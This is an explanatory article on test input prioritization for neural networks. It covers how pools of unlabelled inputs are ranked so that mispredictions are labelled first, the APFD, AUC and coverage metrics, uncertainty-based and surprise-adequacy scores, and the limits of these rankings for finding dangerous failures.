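# Test input prioritization for neural networks and what it can show about safety

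## Testing a neural network when labels are scarce

Test input prioritization orders a collection of inputs so that people first check the ones a neural network has most likely got wrong. This is useful because a network can process thousands of inputs in seconds, but a person, sometimes an expert, usually has to judge whether the outputs are right, and can check only a small part of the collection.

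Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers fit a classifier to training data, examples whose correct classes (the labels) they know, and then measure its performance on test data, labelled examples not used in training. As its last step, a typical classifier turns one raw number per class into a softmax output, a list of scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each raw number and divides by the total, so raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with a score of 0.67 are right 67% of the time, even though the scores look like probabilities.

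Benchmark test data normally come from the same source as the training data, but inputs in use often don't. A difference between the training data and the data a model later receives is called a distribution shift. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing*, a survey of 90 papers by Hu, Guo and colleagues, describes two ways of studying it. Researchers can create a shift artificially, for instance by adding fog to photographs, or they can collect shifted data, for instance wildlife pictures from camera traps that supplied none of the training images. Under either kind of shift, the accuracy measured before release may no longer hold, and the new inputs needed to check it arrive without labels.

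People have to supply the labels because, as Byun, Sharma and colleagues (2019) note in *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks*, nobody would need the network if a program could already supply the right answers. Some labeling also requires scarce skills, and Li, Li and colleagues (2021) give medical images and malware as examples in *TestRank*. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that several annotators usually have to label the same item before anyone trusts the result.

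One of the text collections in that 2026 study holds 70,000 encyclopedia entries, and the classifier under test sorts 99.03% of them correctly. An annotator who spent ten seconds on each entry would need about 194 hours to read them all and would find roughly 680 errors. If a good ordering put most of those errors among the first few thousand entries, the annotator could find most of them in a couple of days.

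The pool is the collection of unlabelled inputs, and the labelling budget is the number of them that people can afford to label. Most studies take the budget as given, but *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) works out how many inputs to label. It assigns a cost *c* to each label and a value *v* to each fault found, keeps estimating how often the next label will reveal a fault, and stops when that rate drops below *c*/*v*. If labels cost $2 and faults are worth $40, labelling continues as long as the estimated rate is at least one fault per twenty labels. Across the paper's experiments, this method found 65–84% of the faults using 9–31% of the labelling budget.

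### From regression testing to neural networks

Software researchers studied how to order tests before the idea was applied to neural networks. In regression testing, programmers re-run a program's tests after each change to see whether it broke something that used to work. Large test suites are slow and use a lot of energy, so researchers looked for ways to start with the tests most likely to fail. By 1999 Gregg Rothermel and colleagues had published an empirical study of such orderings. One of the measures that software engineers now use to score rankings for neural networks comes from this literature.

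An ordinary regression test normally comes with its expected output, so a machine can decide whether the program passed, and a good ordering mainly saves time. For a neural network, however, the expected output, which testers call the oracle, is missing. Weiss and Tonella (2022) observe in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* that prioritization still saves computing time but also has to reduce the cost of labelling. Computing the order can take very little time; one of the scores they tested ordered a test set of handwritten digits in under two seconds.

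In an early version of the idea for neural networks, Byun and colleagues reasoned that a network's own computation on an input might show, before anyone labels the input, whether the output is suspect. They tried three kinds of signal: how spread out the softmax scores are, how much the output varies when parts of the network are switched off at random, and how far the network's internal activity is from its activity on training data. The model's own uncertainty has since become the usual baseline. They tested the signals on digit recognition and on TaxiNet, a research prototype that uses images of a simulated runway to estimate a taxiing aircraft's distance and angle from the centre line.

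Researchers working on test input prioritization also borrowed from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which developers choose which unlabelled examples to label and train on next. In active learning the best example is the one that most improves the next model, whereas a tester wants inputs that expose errors in the current one. An input can be useful for training even if the current model already classifies it correctly.

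Test prioritization ranks the whole pool of inputs, while test selection picks a fixed number of them. A ranking can be turned into a selection by keeping as many of the top inputs as the labeling budget allows, which is why Li and colleagues in 2026 treat prioritization as the more general tool. A selection can't be turned into a ranking in the same way, because the selected inputs may have no order, and a method that picks inputs to complement one another may not rank the ones it rejected.

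*Test selection* often means the same thing as prioritization, but *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), another survey, uses "selection" only for choosing inputs to label and retrain on, and "minimization" for choosing a subset from which to estimate accuracy. Hu and colleagues collected 46 papers on finding wrongly predicted inputs and found 14 names for the task, including bug detection, failure prediction and misbehaviour prediction. The purpose matters more than the name, because estimating a model's accuracy requires a representative sample of the pool, and the top of a good ranking is deliberately unrepresentative. For example, a model that errs on 1% of its inputs may err on half of the first hundred in the ranking.

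### Mispredictions and faults

A misprediction is an input on which the model's output is wrong. For a classifier, the predicted class differs from the true one. For a model that outputs a number, someone has to decide how large an error must be to count as a misprediction. Byun and colleagues scaled TaxiNet's outputs to lie between −1 and 1 and counted an output as wrong when its average error exceeded 0.25.

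A fault is an underlying cause of mispredictions, and one fault may produce many of them. TestRank reports a manual inspection of one image classifier's errors, which found many of them concentrated in two classes with too little training data. These errors are many separate mispredictions, but they might be only two faults, or even one, since the remedy for both classes is more data of a known kind.

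Much of the literature uses "fault" for both a misprediction and the defect that causes it. Traditional testing keeps them separate when scoring: each fault counts once, at the position of the first test that reveals it, and later tests that reveal the same fault add nothing. Weiss and Tonella state that they treat each misclassified input as a unique fault. Li and colleagues (2021) define a bug as a defect that a misclassified input can uncover, but they try to maximize the number of misclassified inputs. So when a paper on neural networks reports that a method found 80% of the faults, it nearly always means 80% of the mispredictions. The number of underlying causes is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer by clustering similar mispredictions.

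### Scoring a ranking

The measure inherited from regression testing is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. Despite the name, what it registers in this field is how early the mispredictions appear. Let the pool hold *N* inputs, of which *M* are mispredictions, and let *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*<sub>M</sub> be their positions in the ranking, with 1 at the top. Then

APFD = 1 − (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*<sub>M</sub>) / (*N* × *M*) + 1 / (2*N*)

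Suppose a ranking of ten inputs puts the two mispredictions at positions 1 and 4. The positions add up to 5, *N* × *M* is 20, and the APFD is 1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.80. An ideal ranking, with the mispredictions at positions 1 and 2, would score 0.90. Calculating APFD requires the label of every input in the pool, so a tester with an unlabelled pool can't do it. Researchers can because they use benchmarks that already have labels, which they hide from the ranking method and then use for scoring.

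Machine learning researchers mostly score rankings by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, instead. The AUC is the chance that the ranking places a randomly chosen misprediction above a randomly chosen correct prediction. The ten-input example has 2 × 8 = 16 such pairs. The misprediction at position 1 is ahead of all eight correct predictions and the one at position 4 is ahead of six, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. Hu and colleagues found that 12 of 13 machine learning papers on the task used ROC measures, while the software engineering papers rarely did.

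The two numbers are tied together exactly. Write *m* for *M*/*N*, the share of mispredictions in the pool. If all the mispredictions came first, their positions would add up to *M*(*M* + 1)/2. Every correct prediction that stands ahead of a misprediction pushes that misprediction down by one place. There are *M*(*N* − *M*) pairs, and a share 1 − AUC of them are in the wrong order, so the positions in fact add up to

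*M*(*M* + 1)/2 + (1 − AUC) × *M*(*N* − *M*)

Dividing this by *N* × *M* and putting it into the APFD formula cancels the 1/(2*N*) and leaves

APFD = *m*/2 + (1 − *m*) × AUC

In the example, 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.80, as before. The relation was known well before anyone applied it to neural network testing. Vuk and Curk (2006), in *ROC Curve, Lift Chart and Calibration Plot*, derived it for the lift chart, a marketing tool that plots how many buyers a firm reaches as it mails households in ranked order. Their formula for the area under that chart, divided by the number of buyers, gives the right-hand side above when mispredictions take the place of buyers. They also noted that the lift chart, unlike the ROC curve, depends on the proportion of buyers in the list.

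That dependence makes the results harder to interpret. A random order has an expected AUC of 0.5, which gives an expected APFD of 0.5 whatever *m* is. A perfect order has an AUC of 1 and an APFD of 1 − *m*/2, so the highest possible score falls as the model's error rate rises. A perfect order scores 0.995 if the model is wrong on 1% of the pool, but only 0.75 if it is wrong on half.

The table applies the formula to Weiss and Tonella's results for DeepGini, an uncertainty score equal to one minus the sum of the squared softmax scores. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from their average accuracies and APFD scores.

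| Pool | Model accuracy | APFD reported | Highest APFD possible | AUC implied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 0.982 | 0.996 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 90.2% | 0.864 | 0.951 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST with corrupted images added | 72.2% | 0.724 | 0.861 | 0.81 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 83.7% | 0.735 | 0.919 | 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 69.2% | 0.709 | 0.846 | 0.80 |

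The score works slightly better on CIFAR-10 than on film reviews when measured by AUC. Its APFD is lower on CIFAR-10 only because that classifier makes nearly twice as many errors. The clothing rows show the same effect within one dataset. Adding corrupted images lowers the APFD by 14 points, but the extra mispredictions alone would have lowered it to about 0.79 if the AUC had stayed at 0.90. Only about half of the drop can therefore reflect worse ranking under distribution shift.

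Within a single pool and a single model, none of this matters, because *m* is fixed and the two measures rank competing methods the same way. Averages and comparisons across pools need more care, as do the names given to reported measures. Byun and colleagues use "APFD" for the area under their curve divided by the area an ideal ranking would have, which raises the maximum to 1 for every pool. Their softmax result of 87.9 for the weakest digit model, which was wrong on 27.1% of its test inputs, corresponds to an ordinary APFD of about 0.76.

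APFD and AUC both describe the whole ranking, including stretches that nobody will ever pay to label. Test relative coverage describes only the part within the budget. It is the number of mispredictions found, divided by the most that anyone could have found with that many labels:

test relative coverage = mispredictions found / min(budget, all mispredictions in the pool)

Test relative coverage comes from Li and colleagues in 2021, who used another name for it. They introduced it because the share of errors found barely separates good methods from bad ones when the budget is small. If 2,000 of 10,000 inputs are mispredictions and the budget is 100, even a perfect method finds only 5% of the mispredictions, so all scores fall between 0 and 5%. With test relative coverage, scores for the same methods can range from 0 to 1.

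Coverage also depends on the misprediction rate *m*, but at the bottom of the scale. When the budget is smaller than the number of mispredictions, random selection scores *m* on average. For example, one TestRank classifier had an accuracy of 70.1%, so *m* was 29.9%, and random ordering scored 30.15% on average. A coverage of 0.4 would be modest for that model but remarkable for one that errs on 1% of its inputs.

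### Failures that matter for safety

All three measures count mispredictions and weight them equally. This suits a developer who wants to find as many errors as possible for the next round of repairs. A safety evaluator more often looks for particular failures, and four properties make a failure worth finding.

A single misprediction can change the assessment of a model if it has a cause that testers did not suspect. Another misread blurred digit adds little once testers have already seen thirty-nine.

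A network may give a wrong output with high confidence. Byun and colleagues suggest that the scores used to rank test inputs could also be computed during operation, to trigger a back-up system when the network's uncertainty seems high. An error whose score indicates low uncertainty would then be missed both in testing, where it would rank near the bottom, and in operation, where it would not trigger the back-up system.

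The failure may be rare. If it occurs once in a million inputs, a pool of 10,000 will probably not contain an example, and prioritization only reorders the inputs already in the pool.

A misprediction may also be severe, meaning that it would do serious harm. Weiss and Tonella point out that a wrong output from the model doesn't always make the surrounding system fail, because the system can sometimes compensate. The usual scoring ignores such differences. Under the TaxiNet threshold, an estimate just over the limit and a wildly wrong one each count as one misprediction, and the stopping rule of Shen and colleagues gives every fault the same value *v*.

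These properties do not always occur together. A model may be confidently wrong about a common, trivial case, or uncertain about one in which an error would kill someone.

The standard measures barely change when a ranking puts a few dangerous mispredictions last. In a pool of 10,000 inputs with 1,000 mispredictions, five of them dangerous, a ranking that puts all 1,000 first scores an APFD of 0.95, the maximum for this pool. If the five dangerous ones are moved to the end, behind all 9,000 correct predictions, no realistic budget would reach them, but the APFD falls only to 0.9455 and the AUC from 1 to 0.995. Test relative coverage stays perfect for any budget up to 995 labels. This ranking would beat nearly every existing method in a published comparison, yet an evaluator who relied on it would see none of the five dangerous mispredictions.

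Real rankings need not behave like that. Dangerous failures may share the traits that reveal ordinary mispredictions, and if they do, a method built to find ordinary mispredictions will also rank dangerous failures early. Researchers have to test this separately for failures with new causes, confident errors, rare failures and severe failures, because a method that does well on one of these may do no better than chance on another.

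## Ranking by the model's own uncertainty

The least compute-intensive way to guess which predictions are wrong is to look at the softmax output. A top score of 0.98 leaves only 0.02 for all the other classes combined, but when the top score is 0.40, another class may have scored nearly as high. To rank inputs by uncertainty, the tester converts each softmax output into a single number and sends the most uncertain inputs to the annotators first. The tester has to run the network on the pool anyway, so the ranking adds almost no computation.

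### Four scores from one output

Write *p*₁, …, *p*<sub>C</sub> for the softmax scores that an input receives over *C* classes. Researchers mostly use four ways of summarizing them.

- Maximum softmax is 1 − max *p*<sub>i</sub>, so a low top score counts as high uncertainty.
- Margin is the highest score minus the second highest. A small margin counts as high uncertainty.
- Entropy, which comes from information theory, is −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>. It is zero when one class has the whole total and reaches its maximum, log *C*, when all classes are level.
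- DeepGini is 1 − Σ *p*<sub>i</sub>².

In *DeepGini*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) explain their formula as the chance that two independent random draws give different classes, when each class's chance of being drawn equals its softmax score. For an output of (0.9, 0.1), this is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18, and for (0.5, 0.5) it is 0.5.

The choice of score can change which of two inputs is checked first. For example, a model might output (0.5, 0.5, 0) for input A and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) for input B.

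| Score | A | B | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| Margin (lower is more uncertain) | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.69 | 1.04 | B |
| DeepGini | 0.5 | 0.625 | B |

Margin uses only the probabilities of the top two classes, which are equal for A. Entropy and DeepGini also depend on how many classes share the probability, and B's is spread over three.

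If softmax scores were true probabilities, the tie would be correct, because both predictions would be wrong half the time. Maximum softmax would then rank inputs by their chance of error, and no other score could be expected to find more mispredictions. DeepGini could find fewer, because it gives 0.56 to an output of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and so ranks it ahead of A, although that prediction would be wrong 40% of the time and A's 50%. Any advantage the other scores have over maximum softmax must therefore come from softmax scores not being true probabilities.

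Feng and colleagues justify DeepGini partly by proving that it has a single maximum, which it reaches when all classes have the same score. They use a Lagrange multiplier λ to require that the scores add up to 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives −2*p*<sub>i</sub> + λ = 0 for every class, so all the *p*<sub>i</sub> must be equal, and this point is a maximum because the second derivatives are negative. But Weiss and Tonella point out that maximum softmax has the same property, and Feng and colleagues themselves say that entropy does too. Only margin lacks it, because A has the lowest possible margin even though one of its classes has a score of zero.

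With two classes, all four scores produce the same order. Let *p* be the higher class score, which is between 0.5 and 1, so the other is 1 − *p*. Maximum softmax is 1 − *p*, margin is 2*p* − 1, DeepGini simplifies to 2*p*(1 − *p*), and entropy is −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). As *p* rises from 0.5 to 1, the margin always grows and the other three always fall, so all four rank inputs by how close *p* is to 0.5. Weiss and Tonella's results show this for film reviews, which the network sorts into positive and negative. The four APFDs are identical, both on the ordinary reviews and when the pool includes corrupted ones.

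The choice of score makes little difference with ten classes either. Bao, Sha and colleagues (*In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection*, 2023) computed all four scores for fifteen image classifiers, and the best and worst APFD for any one classifier never differed by more than 0.008.

### Monte Carlo dropout

A single softmax output shows how one network divides its total among the classes. Monte Carlo dropout estimates how much that division would change if the network were slightly different. It reuses dropout, a training technique that switches off a random set of neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off after training, but for this method the tester leaves it on and proceeds as follows.

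1. Run the same input through the network *T* times. Each run switches off a different random set of neurons, so the outputs vary.
2. Average the *T* softmax outputs class by class.
3. Compute the entropy of the average, or measure how much the runs disagree with one another.
4. Rank the inputs by the result.

The two options in step 3 can give very different results. Suppose half of the runs on one input output (0.9, 0.1) and the other half output (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible entropy, and each class's score has a variance of 0.16. If every run on a second input outputs (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same but the variance is zero. A ranking by variance would put the second input last, even though the network scores both classes equally in every run.

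The method has more theory behind it than the softmax scores do. Byun and colleagues cite a proof by Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani that a network with dropout before every weight layer approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. In practice, the theory has brought little benefit. *FAST* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on eight image classifiers, with 50 runs per input. On ordinary data, its rankings were slightly worse than DeepGini's on average and took more than 200 times as long to compute.

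### Why uncertainty should predict error

Ma, Papadakis and colleagues (2019), in *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems*, spell out the reasoning that most of these methods take for granted. It depends on the idea of a decision boundary, the set of possible inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. As premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Mispredictions lie mostly near decision boundaries.
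2. The softmax output shows how near an input is to a boundary.
3. Inputs with uncertain outputs are therefore more likely to be mispredictions.

The first premise holds when the network has learned its task well. The network mispredicts inputs that fall between its learned boundary and the true boundary between the classes. If the two boundaries are close together, all the errors lie in a thin strip beside the learned one. But suppose every camel in the training images stood on sand and every horse on grass, and the network learned to tell them apart by the ground. A horse on a beach may then lie deep inside the region the network assigns to camels, and no uncertainty score will pick it out.

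The premise should therefore weaken as networks get worse, and Byun and colleagues' results fit that. They trained four networks on one collection of handwritten digits and tested them on a related one. All four were at least 97.7% accurate on held-out digits from the first collection, but their accuracies on the second were 95.7%, 89.7%, 86.1% and 72.9%. The softmax rankings got worse in the same order, with AUCs of about 0.95, 0.91, 0.88 and 0.86 (converted from the published scores). Byun and colleagues suggest distribution shift as the cause. If they are right, the ranking becomes less reliable when a tester most needs new labels.

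The effect of undertraining on the ranking is less clear. In Bao and colleagues' study, three networks trained on only 5,000 images from the STL-10 photograph collection were about 54% accurate. DeepGini's AUC was roughly 0.75 for these networks and 0.95 for networks that classify handwritten digits, but photographs are also harder to classify than digits. Among three networks that the same researchers trained to classify house numbers, the least accurate had the highest AUC, so low accuracy alone doesn't make a ranking poor.

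The second premise is exactly true on the boundary, where the top two scores are equal and the margin is zero. Further away, the scores also depend on the scale of the raw numbers that go into the softmax function. Doubling the raw numbers, for example from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, leaves the prediction and every boundary unchanged but raises the top score from 0.67 to 0.87.

A network whose softmax scores match its success rate is called calibrated. Many networks are overconfident, so they are right less often than their scores imply. Overconfidence does only limited damage to a ranking, because a ranking uses only the order of the scores. Doubling every raw number can't change that order when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more, though usually only a little. For example, B's output becomes about (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) while A's stays the same, so maximum softmax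 now puts A first and DeepGini ties them. Weiss and Tonella note that much of the criticism of softmax scores concerns their failure to give the absolute probability of an error, which a tester who only wants an ordering doesn't need.

Uneven overconfidence makes the ranking worse because it puts some errors behind correct predictions. Bao and colleagues show examples from a network trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs. It labelled a horse as a bird and a truck as a cat, each with a confidence of 0.99, and correctly labelled an airplane with a confidence of only 0.32. Any of the four scores would send an annotator to the airplane long before the horse or the truck. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) also criticizes current methods for spending part of the budget on hard inputs that the network classifies correctly.

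The conclusion therefore applies only on average. Feng and colleagues concede that their assumption is "not necessarily true" because a wrong class may still receive a clearly higher score than the right one.

### The early experiments

The original DeepGini study used two networks for each of four image collections (handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10). The networks had between 42 and 7,242 neurons. Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with rankings based on neuron coverage and related measures. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons or activation ranges that a set of tests has exercised. They ranked the ordinary test images alone and then mixed with adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to change the network's prediction.

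The paper gives detailed rankings for one of the eight networks, a 258-neuron digit classifier, and reports similar trends for the rest. Feng and colleagues rescaled APFD so that the worst possible order scores 0 and the best scores 1, which makes the scores equal to AUCs. DeepGini scored 0.984 on the ordinary images and 0.991 on the mixture. The coverage rankings that finished within 12 hours scored between 0.02 and 0.66 on the ordinary images.

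This was strong evidence for using the softmax output instead of coverage, but no evidence for the DeepGini formula in particular, because the study didn't include maximum softmax, margin or entropy. Feng and colleagues discussed entropy but preferred DeepGini because squares are easier to compute than logarithms.

The adversarial images also made the task easier. Weiss and Tonella explain that most attacks change an image just enough to give a wrong class the highest score. The right class usually keeps a high score too, so the output looks uncertain and all the softmax-based uncertainty measures flag it. When Weiss and Tonella replicated the study with corrupted digits, such as blurred or noisy ones, instead of adversarial images, DeepGini's APFD was 0.878, or an AUC of about 0.90.

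Ma and colleagues chose more accurate networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for clothing images, each right on more than 92% of its validation images. They marked the classification of each of 10,000 test images as right or wrong and calculated how strongly that mark correlated with each uncertainty score. The scores were maximum softmax and several measures of disagreement among 50 dropout runs. The correlations were around 0.4 on real images, and around 0.6 after they added 5,000 adversarial images. Surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's activation trace lies from those of the training data, had correlations below 0.08 on the real images. Later studies have found it much more competitive. In Chen and colleagues' tests, one version came within about 0.01 of DeepGini's average APFD on ordinary data.

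A correlation with a right-or-wrong mark depends on how common errors are, so the rise from 0.4 to 0.6 need not mean that the scores got better at separating right predictions from wrong ones. The network misclassified about 8% of the real CIFAR-10 images, and adding 5,000 images that all fool it raises the share of errors to about 38%. If the scores separated right from wrong exactly as well as before, with the same spread within each group, this change alone would raise an ordinary (Pearson) correlation of 0.4 to about 0.62. Maximum softmax rose well beyond that on CIFAR-10, to about 0.87, which fits Weiss and Tonella's explanation of why adversarial images are easy to flag.

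A third test separated the effect of tampering from the effect of misclassification. For each collection, Ma and colleagues took 100 images that an attack had just pushed into a wrong class, and 100 from one step earlier in the attack, which the network still classified correctly. Maximum softmax barely distinguished the two groups, with Pearson correlations of 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on clothing. Ma and colleagues write that none of the scores did well on either collection, but their table gives two of the dropout measures correlations of 0.76 and 0.79 on CIFAR-10, and close to zero on clothing. In the earlier tests, maximum softmax had mostly been detecting tampering, which is easier than detecting a wrong prediction.

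### Correcting the scores

Researchers have since tried to correct the softmax output before computing a score from it. Li and colleagues (2026) still describe uncertainty methods as more effective than those based on coverage or surprise, and they give unreliable confidence as the reason for two such corrections.

Bao and colleagues' method, nearest neighbour smoothing (NNS), compares each input with similar ones. It represents every input in the pool as a vector, taken either from an inner layer of the network under test or from a separate network trained without labels. It then finds the *k* inputs with the closest vectors, averages their softmax outputs, and mixes the average with the input's own output:

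smoothed output = α × own output + (1 − α) × average output of the neighbours

The usual settings are *k* = 10 and α = 0.5. The network called the horse a bird with a score of 0.99, and we assume for simplicity that the remaining 0.01 went to "horse". The horse's closest neighbours were horses that the network recognized with scores of about 0.99, so smoothing brings both classes to roughly 0.5 and raises DeepGini from 0.02 to 0.5. For the airplane, DeepGini falls. The network confidently classified nearly all of the airplane's neighbours as airplanes, so smoothing raises its top score from 0.32 to about 0.65.

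NNS can move a misclassified input up the ranking only if the network's predictions for its neighbours are uncertain or differ from its prediction for the input. Those predictions don't need to be correct. If the network classifies a whole group of similar horses as birds, each with a score of 0.99, smoothing changes nothing and the group stays at the bottom of the ranking. NNS can therefore move isolated errors up the ranking more easily than clusters of errors with a common cause. Bao and colleagues also argue that NNS makes the selected inputs more diverse by penalizing those whose neighbours have already been selected. The formula has no such penalty, because an input's score doesn't depend on which inputs have already been selected.

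On ordinary data, smoothing raised APFD by an average of 0.3% to 6.1% over the unsmoothed scores, depending on the image collection and the source of the vectors. For one of the weak STL-10 networks, smoothing with the network's own vectors raised DeepGini's APFD only from 0.660 to 0.665, while vectors from the separate network raised it to 0.728. Vectors from a poorly trained network are evidently a poor measure of which images are alike. On corrupted clothing images, however, the separate vectors made the ranking slightly worse.

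Chen and colleagues looked inside the network for the source of false confidence. They measured how much individual features (the outputs of single neurons or filters in a late layer) contribute to the top score. Some features contributed almost nothing to confident correct predictions but a lot to confident wrong ones. Their method, FAST, removes these features in two stages.

In the preparation stage, the method collects training images of each class that the network classifies correctly and with high confidence. It switches off one feature at a time, records how far the average score for that class falls, and marks the least important features, typically 3–10% of the total. In the ranking stage, it runs each new input once to get the predicted class, sets the features marked for that class to zero, and recomputes the remaining layers. It then computes DeepGini or another score from the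 new output.

| Method | Average APFD, ordinary data | Average APFD, corrupted data | Seconds per 10,000 inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepGini | 0.830 | 0.712 | under 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.823 | 0.712 | 1,144 |
| NNS | 0.839 | 0.724 | 368 |
| FAST | 0.854 | 0.736 | 122 |

These are Chen and colleagues' own averages over eight image classifiers. The gains were smaller on film reviews and spoken commands, a little under 0.01 for each. Removing too many features makes the ranking worse than plain DeepGini, and removing them from an early layer sometimes does too. FAST can also miss confident errors because it keeps the features that matter most for correct predictions of a class, and those features strongly affect confident errors too. If a horse on sand activates the same features as a real camel, the wrong prediction of "camel" keeps its high score.

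*Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* compares a network's predictions at several checkpoints, which are copies saved during training, instead of using a single output. It treats an input as suspect if the predictions vary. This requires the saved copies, which a tester who receives only the finished network won't have.

### Models without a softmax output

Maximum softmax, margin, entropy and DeepGini all need a list of class scores, and NNS and FAST only adjust that list. A regression model doesn't produce one, because it outputs a quantity such as a distance or an angle. Testers can instead measure how much its output varies, either across Monte Carlo dropout runs or across an ensemble, a set of networks trained separately for the same task. Dropout avoids the extra training that an ensemble requires, but the tester has to choose how many neurons to switch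 off, and has to add dropout layers if the network was trained without them. According to Ma and colleagues, switching off too many neurons damages the predictions, and switching off too few produces too little variation to measure.

Byun and colleagues used dropout in this way on TaxiNet, their runway prototype. With 100 runs per image, the variance of the output ranked mispredictions with an AUC of about 0.86 for the more accurate of two networks and 0.76 for the other. Cutting the runs to 10 made both rankings worse. The images with the highest variance included views of a runway intersection where no centre line was visible.

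## Ranking by distance from the training data

When a network is confidently wrong, its softmax output doesn't reveal the error, but the activity inside the network might. In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed scoring each new input by comparing the activity it produces with the activity produced by the training data. They expected networks to err more often on inputs unlike the training data, and *MetaSel* (2025), which concerns test selection for fine-tuned networks, gives the same reason for using their scores.

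A tester ranks a pool by surprise adequacy in four steps.

1. Run the training data through the finished network and record the activation trace of each input, meaning the list of values that the neurons in a chosen layer take.
2. Run a new input and record its trace.
3. Measure how unusual the new trace is among the recorded ones.
4. Repeat this for the whole pool and put the most surprising inputs first.

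Unlike a softmax score, this requires the training data and access to the network's neurons.

### Three measures of surprise

Kim and colleagues gave two formulas for step 3. Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces fill the space around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a bell-shaped hump over each training trace and averages the heights of all the humps at the new trace. If that average is *f*, then

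LSA = −log *f*

so a trace in an emptier region gets a higher score.

Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) works only for classifiers. Let *a* be the trace of the new input, *t*₁ the nearest training trace that has the same predicted class, and *t*₂ the trace nearest to *t*₁ that has a different predicted class. Then

DSA = distance(*a*, *t*₁) / distance(*t*₁, *t*₂)

Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, added a cheaper version that replaces the training traces with a summary of them: their mean μ and their covariance matrix *S*, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons vary together. The Mahalanobis version (MDSA) is

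MDSA = √((*a* − μ)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*a* − μ))

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's trace is from the mean of the training traces, giving more weight to differences in directions where the training traces vary little.

Suppose the chosen layer has two neurons, so each trace is a point on a plane. Four training images that the network classifies as camels have traces at (0, 2), (4, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 3), and the nearest horse trace is at (7, 2). The network classifies two new images, P and Q, as camels. P's trace is at (5, 2) and Q's is at (2, 4).

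P and Q are both one unit from the nearest camel trace. For P, that trace is (4, 2), which is three units from the horse trace, so the DSA is 1/3. For Q, it is (2, 3), which is 5.10 units from the horse trace, so the DSA is 1/5.10, or about 0.20.

The camel traces have a mean of (2, 2), a variance of 2 along the first neuron and 0.5 along the second, and no correlation. P is three units from the mean along the first neuron, so its MDSA is √(9/2), or 2.12. Q is only two units from the mean, but along the second neuron, where the traces vary less, so its MDSA is √(4/0.5), or 2.83. For LSA, humps with the same variances as the camel traces give a density of 0.034 at P and 0.015 at Q.

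| Score | P | Q | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSA | 3.38 | 4.19 | Q |
| DSA | 0.33 | 0.20 | P |
| MDSA | 2.12 | 2.83 | Q |

DSA ranks P first because P is nearer the horses. Kim and colleagues intended this because they considered inputs near a class boundary more valuable as tests. DSA therefore overlaps with the uncertainty scores, which also rank inputs near a boundary highly. LSA and MDSA rank Q first, although Q is further from the horses and might well have a confident softmax output. Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of signal in one ranking.

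The LSA order also depends on the width of the humps, or bandwidth. With round humps of variance 1 in both directions, P would score 3.70 and Q 3.65, so P would come first. In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) found that the bandwidth strongly affected how well LSA worked and how much its results varied from one trained network to the next.

### Classes, layers and computing time

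In the example, the tester uses the per-class variant, comparing each new image only with the camels because the network called it a camel. If the tester pooled all the training traces instead, an image that the network calls a camel but whose trace lies among the horses would look familiar. DSA uses the predicted class by definition, while for LSA and MDSA this is an option that Kim and colleagues recommend for classifiers.

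Even within one class, the traces may form several clusters. If camels photographed by day and by night formed two, their common mean could fall in the empty space between them. An image whose trace fell at that mean would have an MDSA of zero while resembling no training image. As remedies, Weiss and Tonella tested fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions and, separately, sorting the traces into clusters and computing an MDSA for each.

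Their results for the variants, averaged over 100 trained networks per image collection, were as follows.

| Variant | APFD, handwritten digits | APFD, CIFAR-10 | Seconds to rank a set of digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSA | 0.925 | 0.612 | 1,060 |
| Per-class LSA | 0.875 | 0.498 | 152 |
| Per-class MDSA | 0.899 | 0.561 | 60 |
| Per-class mixture | 0.896 | 0.527 | 107 |
| Per-class clustered MDSA | 0.799 | 0.514 | 134 |

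On CIFAR-10, per-class LSA did no better than a random order. Among the measures of distance from the training data, DSA did best on both collections, but it trailed the softmax scores. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* that DSA exposed the most mispredictions in 21 of 22 classification settings.

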